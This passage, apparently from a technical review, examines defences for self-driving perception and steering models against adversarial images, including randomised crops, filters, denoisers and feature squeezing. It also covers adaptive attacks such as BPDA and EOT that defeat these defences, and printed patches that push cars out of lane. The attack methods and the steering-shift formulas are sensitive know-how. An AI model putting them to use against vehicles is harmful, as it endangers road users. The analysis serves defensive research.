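| Gaussian noise | 0.30 → 4.51 | 0.01 → −0.21 | 0.03 → −11.44 | 0.14 → −24.18 | 70.5% → 83.0% |
| Gradient sign | 18.34 → 4.62 | 4.25 → 0.40 | 3.92 → −10.23 | 4.65 → −21.99 | 72.7% → 75.6% |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 → 5.04 | 8.43 → −0.20 | 8.11 → −11.56 | 8.49 → −21.25 | 95.1% → 93.4% |
| CAP-Attack / RP2 | 29.62 → 4.73 | 6.73 → 0.16 | 6.42 → −11.44 | 6.83 → −21.38 | 89.0% → 87.4% |

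At close range, randomisation greatly reduces the error caused by Auto-PGD, a strong attack. The attack makes a car 10 metres ahead look about 44 metres away, which could delay braking dangerously. With randomisation, the car looks about 15 metres away.

Beyond 60 metres, the defence causes larger errors than any of the attacks. Under Gaussian noise, the undefended model's average error is only 0.14 metres, but with randomisation the model estimates that the car ahead is about 24 metres closer than it is. An error in this direction is less likely to cause a collision with the car ahead, but it could make the following car brake unnecessarily. The two filtering transformations that Chen and colleagues tested never produced an average error above 3 metres at this range.

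The randomised errors are also nearly the same whichever attack was used. Between 0 and 20 metres, the undefended errors range from 0.30 to 34.45 metres, and the randomised ones only from 4.51 to 5.04. The transformation probably determines the average output, with the attack contributing very little. Chen and colleagues report no randomised results on clean frames, which would test this inference directly. If it is right, the defence removes most of the attack's effect, as its inventors intended, but adds a bias of its own.

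Chen and colleagues attribute the long-range errors to the small number of pixels that a distant car occupies, which random changes can distort or erase. The results fit this explanation, and also a more specific version of it, in which the model lost some of its information about distance and fell back on a typical value. If cars were spread evenly within each range, the randomised model placed cars that were 10, 30, 50 and 70 metres away at about 15, 30, 39 and 48 metres. It therefore overestimated the distance of near cars and underestimated that of distant ones. Resizing alone would have a different effect, since enlarging the picture by 10% should make every car, near or distant, look about 9% closer.

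Between 20 and 40 metres, the averages may make the defence look more effective than it is, because they are averages of signed errors, and errors in opposite directions cancel. A mean of −0.20 metres could come from accurate predictions or from large errors in both directions, and Chen and colleagues do not report absolute errors.

For stop signs, randomisation changed the score by between −1.7 and +12.5 percentage points, with no collapse like the one in long-range distances. The models, images and attacks differ, so the comparison is not a clean test of classification against regression. A detector also predicts a continuous output, the position of a box, but the scoring rule ignores any error that leaves half of the overlap intact, much as a change within a classifier's margin leaves the label the same.

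These figures in metres can't be converted into degrees of steering angle. The apparent distance of a car depends mainly on its size in the picture, so resizing matters most, whereas steering depends more on where the road lies from left to right. Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that a randomisation defence can give a driving model's continuous output a large bias, but not how large the bias would be for a steering angle.

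### Undoing the transformation

A defender knows which transformation the program drew, so in principle the program can correct for it. If c(T) is the change in steering that the transformation T should cause, the corrected average is

ŷ = (1/N) Σ [f(Tᵢx) − c(Tᵢ)]

Pomerleau used the same calculation to correct ALVINN's training labels, but here the program subtracts the change instead of adding it. For random crops of up to 10 pixels, c is about 3 degrees at the steering wheel per pixel. If the network responds with only 26 degrees to a shift that requires 30, as in an earlier example, the correction removes slightly too much and leaves an error of 0.4 degrees per pixel. The jitter of a single run then falls from 17 degrees to 2.3, and the mean of 16 runs has a jitter of 0.6 degrees.

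The correction works only as well as c matches the real network's response to shifts. The theoretical value of c depends on the look-ahead distance, which nobody sets explicitly in a network trained on human steering. An engineer could instead measure the response by running the network on clean images with known shifts and fitting a line, though straight roads and bends might need different lines. The road also has to stay in the image, because no correction can restore a lane line that the crop has cut off.

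For distance, the corresponding correction is to multiply the prediction by the enlargement factor. This would not correct Chen and colleagues' results, because their error changes sign between near and distant cars. A calibration curve that mapped 48 metres back to 70 might correct them, but only if the model's output still followed the true distance reliably from frame to frame.

Correcting the output removes only the error that the defence introduced. If the attack's perturbation adds 5 degrees to every run, the corrected mean is still 5 degrees off. Averaging reduces this error only if the perturbation's effect varies between the shifted copies.

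Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, make the correction inside the network. They shift the image by every whole number of pixels up to a limit d in each direction, which gives (2d + 1)² copies, or 49 for d = 3. The early layers turn each copy into a feature map, a grid that records what they detected at each place. The program moves each map back by the amount of its shift, averages the maps and passes the result once through the remaining layers:

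φ̂(x) = (1/N) Σ Aᵢ(φ(gᵢx))

Here gᵢ is the shift, φ is the early layers, and Aᵢ is the step that moves the features back. This step returns the road to its original position, so the shift should not affect the later layers as a turn of the car would. "Stochastic resonance" is a term from physics for using added noise to recover a signal too weak for a coarse measuring device to detect.

The method assumes that the perturbation disturbs each shifted copy differently. If the disturbances were unrelated, averaging N maps would shrink them by a factor of √N, or 7 for 49 copies. Lao and colleagues measured how similar the disturbances were in an image classifier and found average correlations of 0.09 to 0.41, depending on the layer. They take this as support for their assumption. But if all the disturbances are equally strong and have an average correlation of ρ, the mean has a relative size of

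√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

which for 49 copies gives 0.33 to 0.65 of the original disturbance, well short of one-seventh. More copies would hardly help, because the size cannot fall below √ρ.

Lao and colleagues tested their method on several tasks with continuous outputs, though not on steering. In stereo matching, a network compares pictures from two cameras to work out distances. On road images under an iterative attack, the method cut the average error from 64.0 to 18.0. A simpler defence that adds random noise did better at this attack strength, with an error of 11.1, but worse against stronger attacks. The method's results were weaker for estimating depth from a single indoor picture, the task most like predicting a steering angle from one front camera. It undid 32.5% of the attack's effect on the RMSE for one network and 7.0% for a larger one.

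Lao and colleagues tested two forms of averaging on optical flow, the movement of each pixel between two video frames. Using the same shifts, they found that realigning and averaging the final outputs gave less protection than averaging features inside the network. This is a reason to prefer averaging features for steering as well, although a steering model reduces the whole image to one number and might behave differently.

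Rotation is harder to undo than a shift. Rotated pixels rarely land exactly on the pixel grid, so the program has to estimate values between pixels, and convolutional networks apply the same filter at every position but not at every angle. Lao and colleagues found that, in every block of layers they measured in an ImageNet classifier, the realigned features matched the originals less closely after rotations than after shifts. Under attack, shifts of up to 1 pixel raised accuracy from 8.5% to 18.4%, and shifts of up to 3 pixels raised it to 21.2%. Rotations raised it to 20.0% at their mildest setting but only 15.2% at their strongest. Small shifts are the better choice for a steering defence that undoes the transformation afterwards.

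In DAVE-2, the natural place to realign the features is after the convolutional layers and before the fully connected layers, which turn positions into a steering command. At that point, a shift of a few pixels in the image moves the features by only a fraction of a cell. Lao and colleagues deal with a similar problem by spreading each cell over the pixels it covers, moving the result back by the exact number of pixels, and averaging it into cells again. This mixes neighbouring cells and could blur the position of a distant lane line.

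How the empty strip at the edge of a shifted picture is filled may also matter for steering. In Lao and colleagues' test, different ways of filling it changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the model was a classifier of small photographs. ALVINN, a steering network, once learned to steer by this kind of artefact.

Running 49 copies increased the time per image from 0.095 to 0.158 seconds when Lao and colleagues used a ResNet-50 classifier on an Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card. Most of that time went on slow code for shifting the images, and the network needed only 0.028 seconds. A car that steers 20 times a second has 0.05 seconds per image. DAVE-2 is a much smaller network than ResNet-50, so it could probably run the copies fast enough.

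## What do denoising, blurring and compression do to the output?

Blurring, compression and denoising leave the road in the same place in the image, so they don't add a false turn to the steering output that needs correcting. Deng and colleagues overlooked this difference from rotation when they claimed that a denoiser has the same problem. A perfect network would steer the same way on a slightly blurred image, so any error comes from the real network's imperfect handling of the blur. Engineers can reduce that error by training the network on blurred images labelled with the original steering commands.

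This argument holds only while the filtered picture still shows enough of the road to steer by.

### How a filter can erase a lane line

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels in a small square around it. It keeps the edges of large areas sharp but removes anything too thin to fill half of the square. In the 200-pixel-wide picture from the illustrative camera in earlier sections, a 12-centimetre lane line is about two pixels wide at 10 metres and one pixel wide at 20 metres. A one-pixel line fills only 3 of the 9 pixels in a 3 × 3 square, so a filter of that size would replace the line with road surface from about 20 metres onwards. A two-pixel line fills 10 of the 25 pixels in a 5 × 5 square, so the larger filter would erase the line from about 10 metres onwards.

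The distant part of the lane lines carries most of the information about bends. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, the middle of the lane is 0.25 metres to one side at a distance of 10 metres, but 4 metres to one side at 40 metres. A network that can no longer detect the distant lines might steer too gently or too late. Its errors would be in the same direction in every frame of the bend, so they would accumulate.

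Ordinary blurring, which averages neighbouring pixels, damages thin lines less than median filtering does. A 3 × 3 average leaves a one-pixel line with a third of its contrast and spreads it over three pixels, without moving its centre. Median filtering also does less damage in larger pictures. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide with the same field of view, the line at 20 metres is 10 pixels wide, and a 3 × 3 median filter hardly changes it. An engineer could therefore filter the full-size picture before shrinking it for the network, but a perturbation coarse enough to survive the shrinking would probably survive such a small filter too.

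Reducing the bit depth can erase a faint line or exaggerate it. With 4 bits, each colour value has 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Road surface at 100 and a worn marking at 108 both round to 102, so the marking disappears. Values of 108 and 112 round to 102 and 119, so a difference of 4 grows to 17. An attacker's perturbation can be erased or exaggerated in the same way, and *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, warns that a badly built filter of this kind may enlarge it. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each, which can weaken a faint line or leave visible edges between blocks.

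A learned denoiser can lose a lane line and still score very well in training. In a picture of 200 × 100 pixels, the part of a line beyond 20 metres covers about 12 pixels. If the line is brighter than the road by 30% of the full range and the denoiser replaces it with road, the root mean square error of the whole picture is only 0.007, less than two brightness levels out of 255. Training that minimises pixel error, as APE-GAN's does, therefore barely penalises the loss of those 12 pixels. Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser is trained by comparing class scores instead. An engineer could adapt this to steering by penalising the difference between the steering commands for the cleaned picture and the original.

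### Filters and the distance to the car ahead

Chen and colleagues tested median blurring and bit-depth reduction in the same experiment as the randomisation defence, on openpilot's estimate of the distance to the car ahead and on a separate stop-sign detector. They also tested DiffPIR, which restores damaged pictures with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic images in many small steps.

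DiffPIR alternates between two operations. First, the diffusion model guesses what a clean version of the current picture would look like. The program then looks for a picture x that minimises

‖y − H(x)‖² + ρ‖x − x₀‖²

where y is the picture it received, H describes how the damage is supposed to have changed the clean picture, x₀ is the diffusion model's guess and ρ is a weight. The first term keeps the result close to the received picture, which may include the attack, while the second pulls it towards what the diffusion model considers realistic. A distant car covers few pixels, so the program can alter it noticeably without changing either term much.

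The table gives average signed distance errors in metres, and its last column gives the stop-sign detection score. A negative error means the estimated distance to the car ahead was shorter than on the clean frame. Chen and colleagues report no filtered results for clean frames, so the best substitute is the random-noise attack, which barely affected the undefended distance estimates.

| Attack | Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m | Stop signs |
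|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 70.5% |
| Random noise | Median blurring | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.89 | −1.89 | 94.6% |
| Random noise | Bit-depth reduction | 1.66 | −0.53 | −2.33 | −2.57 | 70.2% |
| Random noise | DiffPIR | −1.06 | −1.33 | −4.32 | −5.27 | 99.5% |
| Auto-PGD | None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 | 95.1% |
| Auto-PGD | Median blurring | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 | 98.8% |
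| Auto-PGD | Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 | 7.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 93.8% |
| Auto-PGD | DiffPIR | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 | 99.5% |

Median blurring and bit-depth reduction do little at close range, where the attack is most dangerous. With either one, a car 10 metres ahead still seems 35 to 39 metres away under Auto-PGD. Chen and colleagues' results show that median blurring reduced close-range error by only 0.7 metres under the gradient sign attack and 8.9 metres under Auto-PGD, although they credit it with removing more than 10 metres under both. A nearby car covers a large part of the picture, so the attacker has room for coarse patterns, which a small filter cannot remove. Between 20 and 40 metres, median blurring increased the error under the gradient sign attack from 4.25 to 6.19 metres.

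Beyond 60 metres, the two filters seem to work much better, but part of the improvement comes from two errors cancelling. If the random-noise result stands in for a clean frame, Auto-PGD adds about 8.4 metres to the undefended distance estimate. With median blurring, the error is −1.89 metres under noise and 2.20 metres under Auto-PGD, so the attack still adds about 4.1 metres. Blurring removed about half of the attack's effect, and its own tendency to make distant cars seem closer offset nearly half of the rest.

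DiffPIR removes most of the attack's effect at every range. By the same calculation, Auto-PGD adds about 6 metres at close range instead of 34, and between 0.3 and 1.5 metres at longer ranges. But DiffPIR also makes distant cars seem 4 to 5 metres closer, even when the only disturbance is noise that the undefended model tolerates. Chen and colleagues suggest that subtle distortions from the restoration may cause this. The bias is much smaller than the 24 metres that randomisation caused under noise at the longest range.

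The same restoration was almost entirely beneficial for stop-sign detection. Under random noise, DiffPIR raised the share of signs detected from 63% to 98% but made the distance estimates worse at every range. The two tests used different models and pictures, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of a continuous output. However, the results show that an engineer cannot approve a restoration program for a driving model just because it helps an object detector.

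DiffPIR is also far too slow, taking 1 to 2 seconds per frame. In that time, a car at 20 m/s travels 20 to 40 metres and a camera at 20 frames per second captures 20 to 40 new frames. The simpler image-processing methods take about 20 milliseconds, or two-fifths of the time between frames.

### Filters in openpilot's lane centring

Steering depends more on the position of the lane than on the size of the car ahead, so a test by Sato, Shen and colleagues in *Dirty Road Can Attack* is more relevant. It used an older version of openpilot, whose network detected the left and right lane lines and predicted a driving path. The network produced 192 points, one metre apart, for each of these three lines, and a separate controller turned the lines into a steering angle. The network's outputs were therefore continuous, but they were not steering commands.

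Their attack uses a printed patch that looks like a dirty road repair. An optimisation program chooses grey stains that make the detected lane bend to one side, while leaving the real lane lines intact and brighter than the stains. An attack succeeds if it makes the car touch the lane line within 2.5 seconds, which they take as the average driver's reaction time. To do this, the car must move 0.735 metres sideways on a highway or 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives, and took less than 0.91 seconds on average.

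Sato and colleagues then placed five defences in front of the network, each at several strengths:

| Defence | Settings tested |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | quality 50 down to 1 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 7 bits down to 2 |
| Added Gaussian noise | standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Median blurring | squares of 5 × 5 to 20 × 20 pixels |
| Autoencoder | four designs |

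An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a shorter description and rebuilds the picture from it. Sato and colleagues trained their autoencoders on driving pictures so that the networks would rebuild ordinary roads well and, ideally, fail to rebuild an attacker's pattern. They left the 80 test scenarios out of the training. For each setting, they recorded how often the attack succeeded and how often openpilot stayed in its lane when there was no patch.

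Every method reduced the attack's success at some settings, but those settings also made openpilot leave its lane in some scenarios even when there was no patch. At the settings that kept openpilot in its lane in every scenario without a patch, the attack still succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenarios. Sato and colleagues suggest that these defences were built to disrupt noise too faint for a person to see, whereas the stains are visible. A filter strong enough to smooth away the stains would probably also weaken worn lane markings. These results are strong evidence against using filters to stop road patches, but weaker evidence about invisible perturbations.

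Without a patch, each of the five methods, including the autoencoder, had at least one setting at which openpilot stayed in its lane in every scenario. A denoiser therefore does not have to disrupt steering, at least by this measure. The measure is coarse, because a filter that moved the car half a metre sideways on a highway would still pass. But Lambertenghi and colleagues' closed-loop drives support the same conclusion, since blur and JPEG artefacts caused far fewer lane departures than shifts did.

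Openpilot's design may also have reduced the filters' effect. Its network carries information over from the previous frame, and its controller can change the steering wheel angle by at most 1.25 degrees per camera frame. A single badly misread frame can therefore move the car only about 0.3 millimetres sideways at 72 km/h. Both features would reduce jitter from a filter, but neither would remove a constant bias. A network like DAVE-2, which processes one frame at a time, would have less protection unless its engineers added a similar limit.

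### Filters in front of a trajectory planner

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested six filters on Alpamayo R1, Nvidia's planner, which predicts 64 waypoints. They degraded the camera images with random noise, darkness or fog rather than an attack, filtered them, and measured how far the planned path moved from the path planned on clean images.

Their measure of this movement is easy to misread because it has the unit of metres without being a distance on the road. If dₜ is the distance between the two versions of waypoint t, they calculate

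D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

If every waypoint moves by 1 metre, D is 8 metres (√64). Dividing D by 8 gives the root mean square movement of a waypoint. A D of 5 metres therefore means a typical movement of only 0.6 metres per waypoint, though Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat a deviation of more than 5 metres as enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed. Some of the movement may also be along the road, which would change the car's speed instead of its direction.

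Without a filter, the average D was 21.6 with weaker noise (standard deviation 30 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255), 23.7 with stronger noise (standard deviation 70), 21.9 in the dark and 21.1 in fog. The table shows how much each filter reduced D; a negative number means an increase. A bilateral filter averages a pixel only with neighbours of similar brightness, which smooths noise while keeping edges fairly sharp.

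| Filter | Gain, noise 30 | Gain, noise 70 | Gain, dark | Gain, fog | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Gaussian blur, 3 × 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gaussian blur, 5 × 5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Median, 3 × 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Median, 5 × 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

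The best average gain, 0.7, is about 3% of the undefended deviation, or 9 centimetres per waypoint. None of the gains was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for each result because running several tests makes a chance success more likely. A gain that fails this standard can still be real, and 23 of the 24 filtered results are slightly better than the undefended ones. But the results are not independent, since the filters process pictures degraded in the same ways. The gains also do not follow the pattern expected from noise removal. The largest gain in fog came from JPEG compression, which cannot remove fog.

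The undefended deviations of 21 to 24 are about twice the study's average of about 10 across all scenarios and types of degradation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj do not explain the difference. If they tested the filters on unusually fragile scenarios, the results may not apply to ordinary driving.

They also divided the cases by severity and found a much larger effect. Filtering reduced the deviation by 9.8 on average where the undefended deviation was above 30, but increased it by 7.9 where it was below 10. They attribute the increase to smoothing, which makes the picture unlike the training data. The reduction corresponds to a typical movement of 1.2 metres per waypoint, and the increase to 1 metre. They conclude that a car should not filter every picture, because mild degradation is much more common than severe, and recommend defences that adapt to the severity.

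The conclusion may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because of regression to the mean. When a measurement depends partly on chance, extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones, whatever happens in between. A tiny change to the picture may make a planner switch between two plausible plans, such as following a car and passing it. If researchers select the cases in which the undefended plan moved furthest, almost any further change to the picture will bring some of those plans back, whereas in cases selected because the plan hardly moved, the same change can only leave the plan alone or make it worse.

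A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a filter neither helps nor harms, so the average deviation is 22 with or without it. Suppose severe cases average 45, mild ones average 5, and the two measurements of each case have a correlation of 0.55. Each group then moves, on average, 45% of the way towards 22. The severe cases improve by about 10 and the mild ones worsen by about 8, almost exactly as in the study.

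Grouping the cases by something other than the measured deviation avoids the problem, and the table already allows grouping by noise strength. Averaged over the six filters, the gain was 0.6 with the weaker noise and 0.5 with the stronger noise. This comparison gives no sign that filters help more when the picture is worse, although even the weaker noise, at 30, is not very mild. A better test would include filtered clean pictures, to measure the harm directly, and a dummy filter that changes the picture imperceptibly, to measure how much of the effect is chance.

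A car could not sort its pictures by how far the output deviates without a defence, because it never has the clean picture for comparison. It would need another sign of severity, such as an estimate of the noise in the picture.

### Comparing the output before and after filtering

A car can also use a filter only to detect attacks, and steer by the unfiltered picture. This method, feature squeezing, comes from Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*. They reasoned that a filter should barely change a model's output for an ordinary picture, but should change it considerably if the output depends on a delicate perturbation. For a steering model f and a filter s, the program raises an alarm when

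|f(x) − f(s(x))| > T

where T is a threshold that the engineer chooses. The cost of a bad filter is then a false alarm or a missed attack, and the steering stays as it was.

Xu and colleagues designed the method for classifiers. They detected 98% of attacks on pictures of handwritten digits and 85% on two collections of photographs by using several filters together, with false alarms on about 5% of clean pictures. The eleven attacks they tested were not adapted to the filters. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), reducing the bit depth worked well against small changes spread over the picture but less well against large changes to a few pixels. A median filter suits large, isolated changes because it replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. Xu and colleagues focused on detection because they did not consider filtering alone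 a reliable defence.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* describes a simpler version of the test for classifiers, which raises an alarm only if filtering changes the predicted class. Changes too small to close the gap between the top two classes don't raise the alarm, so nobody has to choose a threshold. Almost any filter changes a steering angle at least slightly, so a steering detector always needs a threshold.

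Deng and colleagues passed each picture through two filters, a 4-bit colour reduction and a median over 2 × 2 pixels, and raised an alarm if either changed the steering output by more than a threshold T. They tried values of T from 0.01 to 0.15 on their three steering models, whose output runs from −1 to 1. At T = 0.05, they detected 78% of attacks and raised false alarms on 5% of clean pictures. Lowering T to 0.01 caught almost all attacks but increased false alarms to 40%. Detection became much worse above 0.05, especially for VGG16.

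The false alarms also directly measure how much mild filters change a steering model's output, although Deng and colleagues did not use them that way. On about 60% of clean pictures, neither filter changed the output by more than 0.01, and on 95% neither changed it by more than 0.05. The models' ordinary error was about 0.1. If 1 stands for 25 degrees at the front wheels, as Tian and colleagues assumed for the same data, 0.01 is a quarter of a degree. The geometry in the earlier sections predicts a change of about this size when the picture is rotated by 2 degrees and the look-ahead is 10 metres.

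For most pictures, these two filters do not cause the "big prediction error" that Deng and colleagues expected from rotation. But on one picture in twenty, at least one of them moved the output by more than 1.25 degrees on the same scale. The figures do not show whether the changes are in both directions or mostly in one. This matters at speed because, with a look-ahead of 40 metres, a constant change of even a quarter of a degree would leave a car steering by pure pursuit 1.2 metres off centre. The figures also do not cover learned denoisers, which Deng and colleagues did not test.

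If an attack moves the output by more than 0.3 and the detector misses it at T = 0.05, both filtered pictures still produce an output within 0.05 of the attacked one, so steering by either would leave at least 0.25 of the shift in place. A detected attack shows only that a filter changed the output, and the new output may still be far from the correct angle.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is low for a collection of photographs but high for a car. At 20 frames per second, it means one false alarm every second on average, or 3,600 in an hour of driving. If an attack lasted two seconds during that hour, the detector would flag about 31 of its 40 frames, so fewer than 1% of all alarms would be real.

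The program could wait for three alarms in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once every 400 seconds, and the program would still notice most attacks within a few frames. Successive frames are very similar, however, so a patch of shade that causes one false alarm will probably cause several. Missed attacks will probably also occur in runs, particularly if the attacker adds the same perturbation to every frame. Deng and colleagues scored frames individually, so their results cannot show how much waiting would help.

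An alarm is useful only if the car can respond in time. A moving car needs a steering command for every frame, so it cannot simply reject a suspicious image as a website can. Handing control to the driver would often be too slow. Sato and colleagues allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to react, and their road patch pushed the car out of its lane in less than one second. The car would have to switch automatically to a fallback, such as the last trusted path or a second sensor, and with a false alarm every second it would do so for much of the journey.

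## Do these defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

In most of the favourable tests so far, the researchers computed the attack on the undefended model and added the defence afterwards, so the perturbation was not designed to withstand the crop or filter. An informed attacker targets the combination f(g(x)), where f is the model and g the defence, and searches for a perturbation that still works after g has altered it.

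If g is smooth, an attacker who knows the defence needs little extra effort, because following the gradient through g and f together is often enough. Learned denoisers such as APE-GAN are neural networks, so they should pose no special obstacle. Other defences are harder to attack because g has no useful gradient or changes at random. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a way round both problems in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

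### Two ways through a defence

Bit-depth reduction has no useful gradient. Rounding removes most small changes to a pixel, so the output stays the same and the attacker cannot tell which direction of change is harmful.

The attacker can get past this by using the real filter in one direction and a stand-in for it in the other. He runs the image through the real filter and the model to get the output. When he works backwards to find the gradient, he replaces the filter with something smooth that behaves similarly. A filter leaves the image nearly unchanged, so the simplest stand-in is to pretend that it did nothing:

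∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. For filters that change the image more, the attacker can train a small network to imitate them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

Randomness calls for a different remedy. An attacker who optimises against one random crop gets a perturbation that fits only that crop. He can instead optimise the average output over all the crops the defence might draw, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

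∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

Here t is a random transformation and E is the average over all draws. At each step the attacker samples some transformations, averages their gradients and uses the average to change the pixels. This method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), requires the attacker to know the range of possible crops, but not which one the program will draw.

### The defences of Guo and Xie

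Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the defences of Guo and colleagues, using EOT against cropping, BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both together against total variance minimisation and quilting. Accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest defence, and the attackers could make the classifier output whichever wrong label they chose every time. The perturbation was the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered, about 1% of the image's magnitude, or roughly one brightness level out of 255. Guo and colleagues had credited their defences' success partly to the attacker not knowing the random draws. Quilting may still be stronger against someone who doesn't know exactly how the program assembles the pieces.

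Xie and colleagues tested their random resizing and padding against attackers who knew about it. Their strongest attack optimised over a small, fixed set of arrangements and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on many more arrangements as "computationally impossible", but an attacker can estimate the average over all 12,528 by drawing a fresh sample at each step. This method, EOT, reduced accuracy to 0.0% without changing any pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

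The same study also defeated PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images with a generative model. Its inventors had thought it too hard to attack end to end, and had reported 46% accuracy under attack on small photographs. BPDA reduced that to 9%. DiffPIR, the restoration program in the previous section, also relies on a generative model and many successive steps, so its good results against untuned attacks may not hold against attacks tuned to it.

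### A barrage of transformations

One response was to use far more transformations. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) proposed BaRT, which randomly selects several of 25 transformations and applies them in random order. They could defeat each transformation individually, but hoped that no single perturbation would work against every combination.

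NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports that, with up to ten transformations per image, a classifier labelled 36% of attacked ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 1.5% for an earlier network trained on attacked images. The claim that BaRT was 24 times better comes from these figures, and the ratio is so large mainly because the earlier figure was close to zero. Accuracy on clean images was 65%, against 76% for the same type of network without the defence. The team's attacks used both BPDA and EOT, so BaRT seemed to have withstood attackers who knew how it worked.

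In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) suspected that the attack had been too weak. They rebuilt BaRT, because its inventors could not release the code, and tested it on ten ImageNet classes. They varied only how the attacker estimated each transformation's gradient. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with nearly all the transformations and with those that have an exact gradient.

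| Attacker's estimate of the gradient | Nearly full BaRT | Only transformations with a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Mostly trained imitations, as in BaRT's own tests | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Pretend each transformation does nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradient wherever there is one | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The attack worked worse with the trained imitations than when it treated the transformations as doing nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation could depend only on input pixels within about 11 positions of it, whereas a crop can move pixels much further across a 224-pixel image. The imitations had also been trained only on unaltered images but received partly transformed ones during an attack, and one poor imitation in a chain of transformations could spoil the whole gradient. They did not test these reasons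 separately, but the table shows that an attack relying on such imitations makes BaRT look more robust than it is. The percentages are not directly comparable with the original ones, because choosing among ten classes is easier than among 1,000.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the best defence of this kind they could, using an automatic search to tune the transformations, and attacked it with an improved version of EOT. The improved attack reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 6.3%, whereas ordinary EOT reduced it only to 70.8% and AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, to 85.5%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, the tuned defence kept 29.9% accuracy under the improved attack, compared with zero for an undefended classifier. Random transformations can therefore still help, but a defender who tested only with AutoAttack would have greatly overestimated how much.

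Each random sample gives a slightly different gradient, and this noise had slowed the attack. The improved attack reduced the variation between gradients and used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

### When the output is a number

One of the improvements suits a steering model particularly well. The ordinary attack computes a loss for every transformed image and averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the classifier's raw scores first and then maximised the gap between the best wrong class and the right one. This objective is a simple difference between average outputs, and it gave less noisy gradients than the usual classification loss. An attacker on a steering model can use the average output itself:

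maximise E[f(t(x + σ))], with no pixel of σ larger than ε

For a small perturbation, the largest shift he can cause is approximately

ε · Σₚ |E[∂f(t(x))/∂xₚ]|

where the sum runs over all pixel values p. The formula shows when a random defence helps. If brightening a pixel steers left for half of the crops and equally far right for the other half, its average effect is zero and it is useless to the attacker. If all the crops agree, averaging gives no protection. The attacker will concentrate on pixels whose effects agree, and probably on patterns coarser than the random shifts.

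Averaging the steering network's output over many small shifts of the image may even help the attacker. The output can change unevenly when the image moves by a pixel. The average is smoother, so its gradient better predicts the effect of larger changes to the image. The attacker can also use more samples than the car, which has about 50 milliseconds per frame.

The attacker does not need every crop to fail either. Suppose a perturbation works on 40% of crops and has no effect on the rest. A classifier that takes a majority vote still gives the right label, but the mean of a steering model's predictions moves by 40% of the full shift. If the full shift is 0.3, the threshold Deng and colleagues used, the mean moves by 0.12, or 3 degrees at the front wheels on the assumed 25-degree scale. In the earlier example of a car steering by pure pursuit with a 10-metre look-ahead, a constant 3-degree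 error leaves the car 0.94 metres off centre, enough to cross the lane line.

Using a single random crop per frame does not avoid the problem, because the shift in the mean still biases the car's course.

The claims above rest on reasoning and calculation. The experiments on EOT and BaRT tested classifiers, so the advantage of a simple objective for steering is an inference from their results.

### Attacks built for a moving camera

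A sticker on another vehicle has to work while its distance and angle change, so designers of physical attacks often optimise over many views from the start. In *Off the Rails*, Halima Bouzidi and colleagues did this with EOT in an attack on driving planners. They pasted a patch onto recorded images of vehicles 5 to 10 metres ahead, covering half of each vehicle's width and half its height. At each training step they randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and sheared the patch.

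A single patch used throughout a recording raised the simulated collision rate of the DiffusionDrive planner from 1.3% to 13.6%, compared with 2.2% for a patch of random texture. The rates of the other three planners rose less, by 1.3 to 6.5 percentage points.

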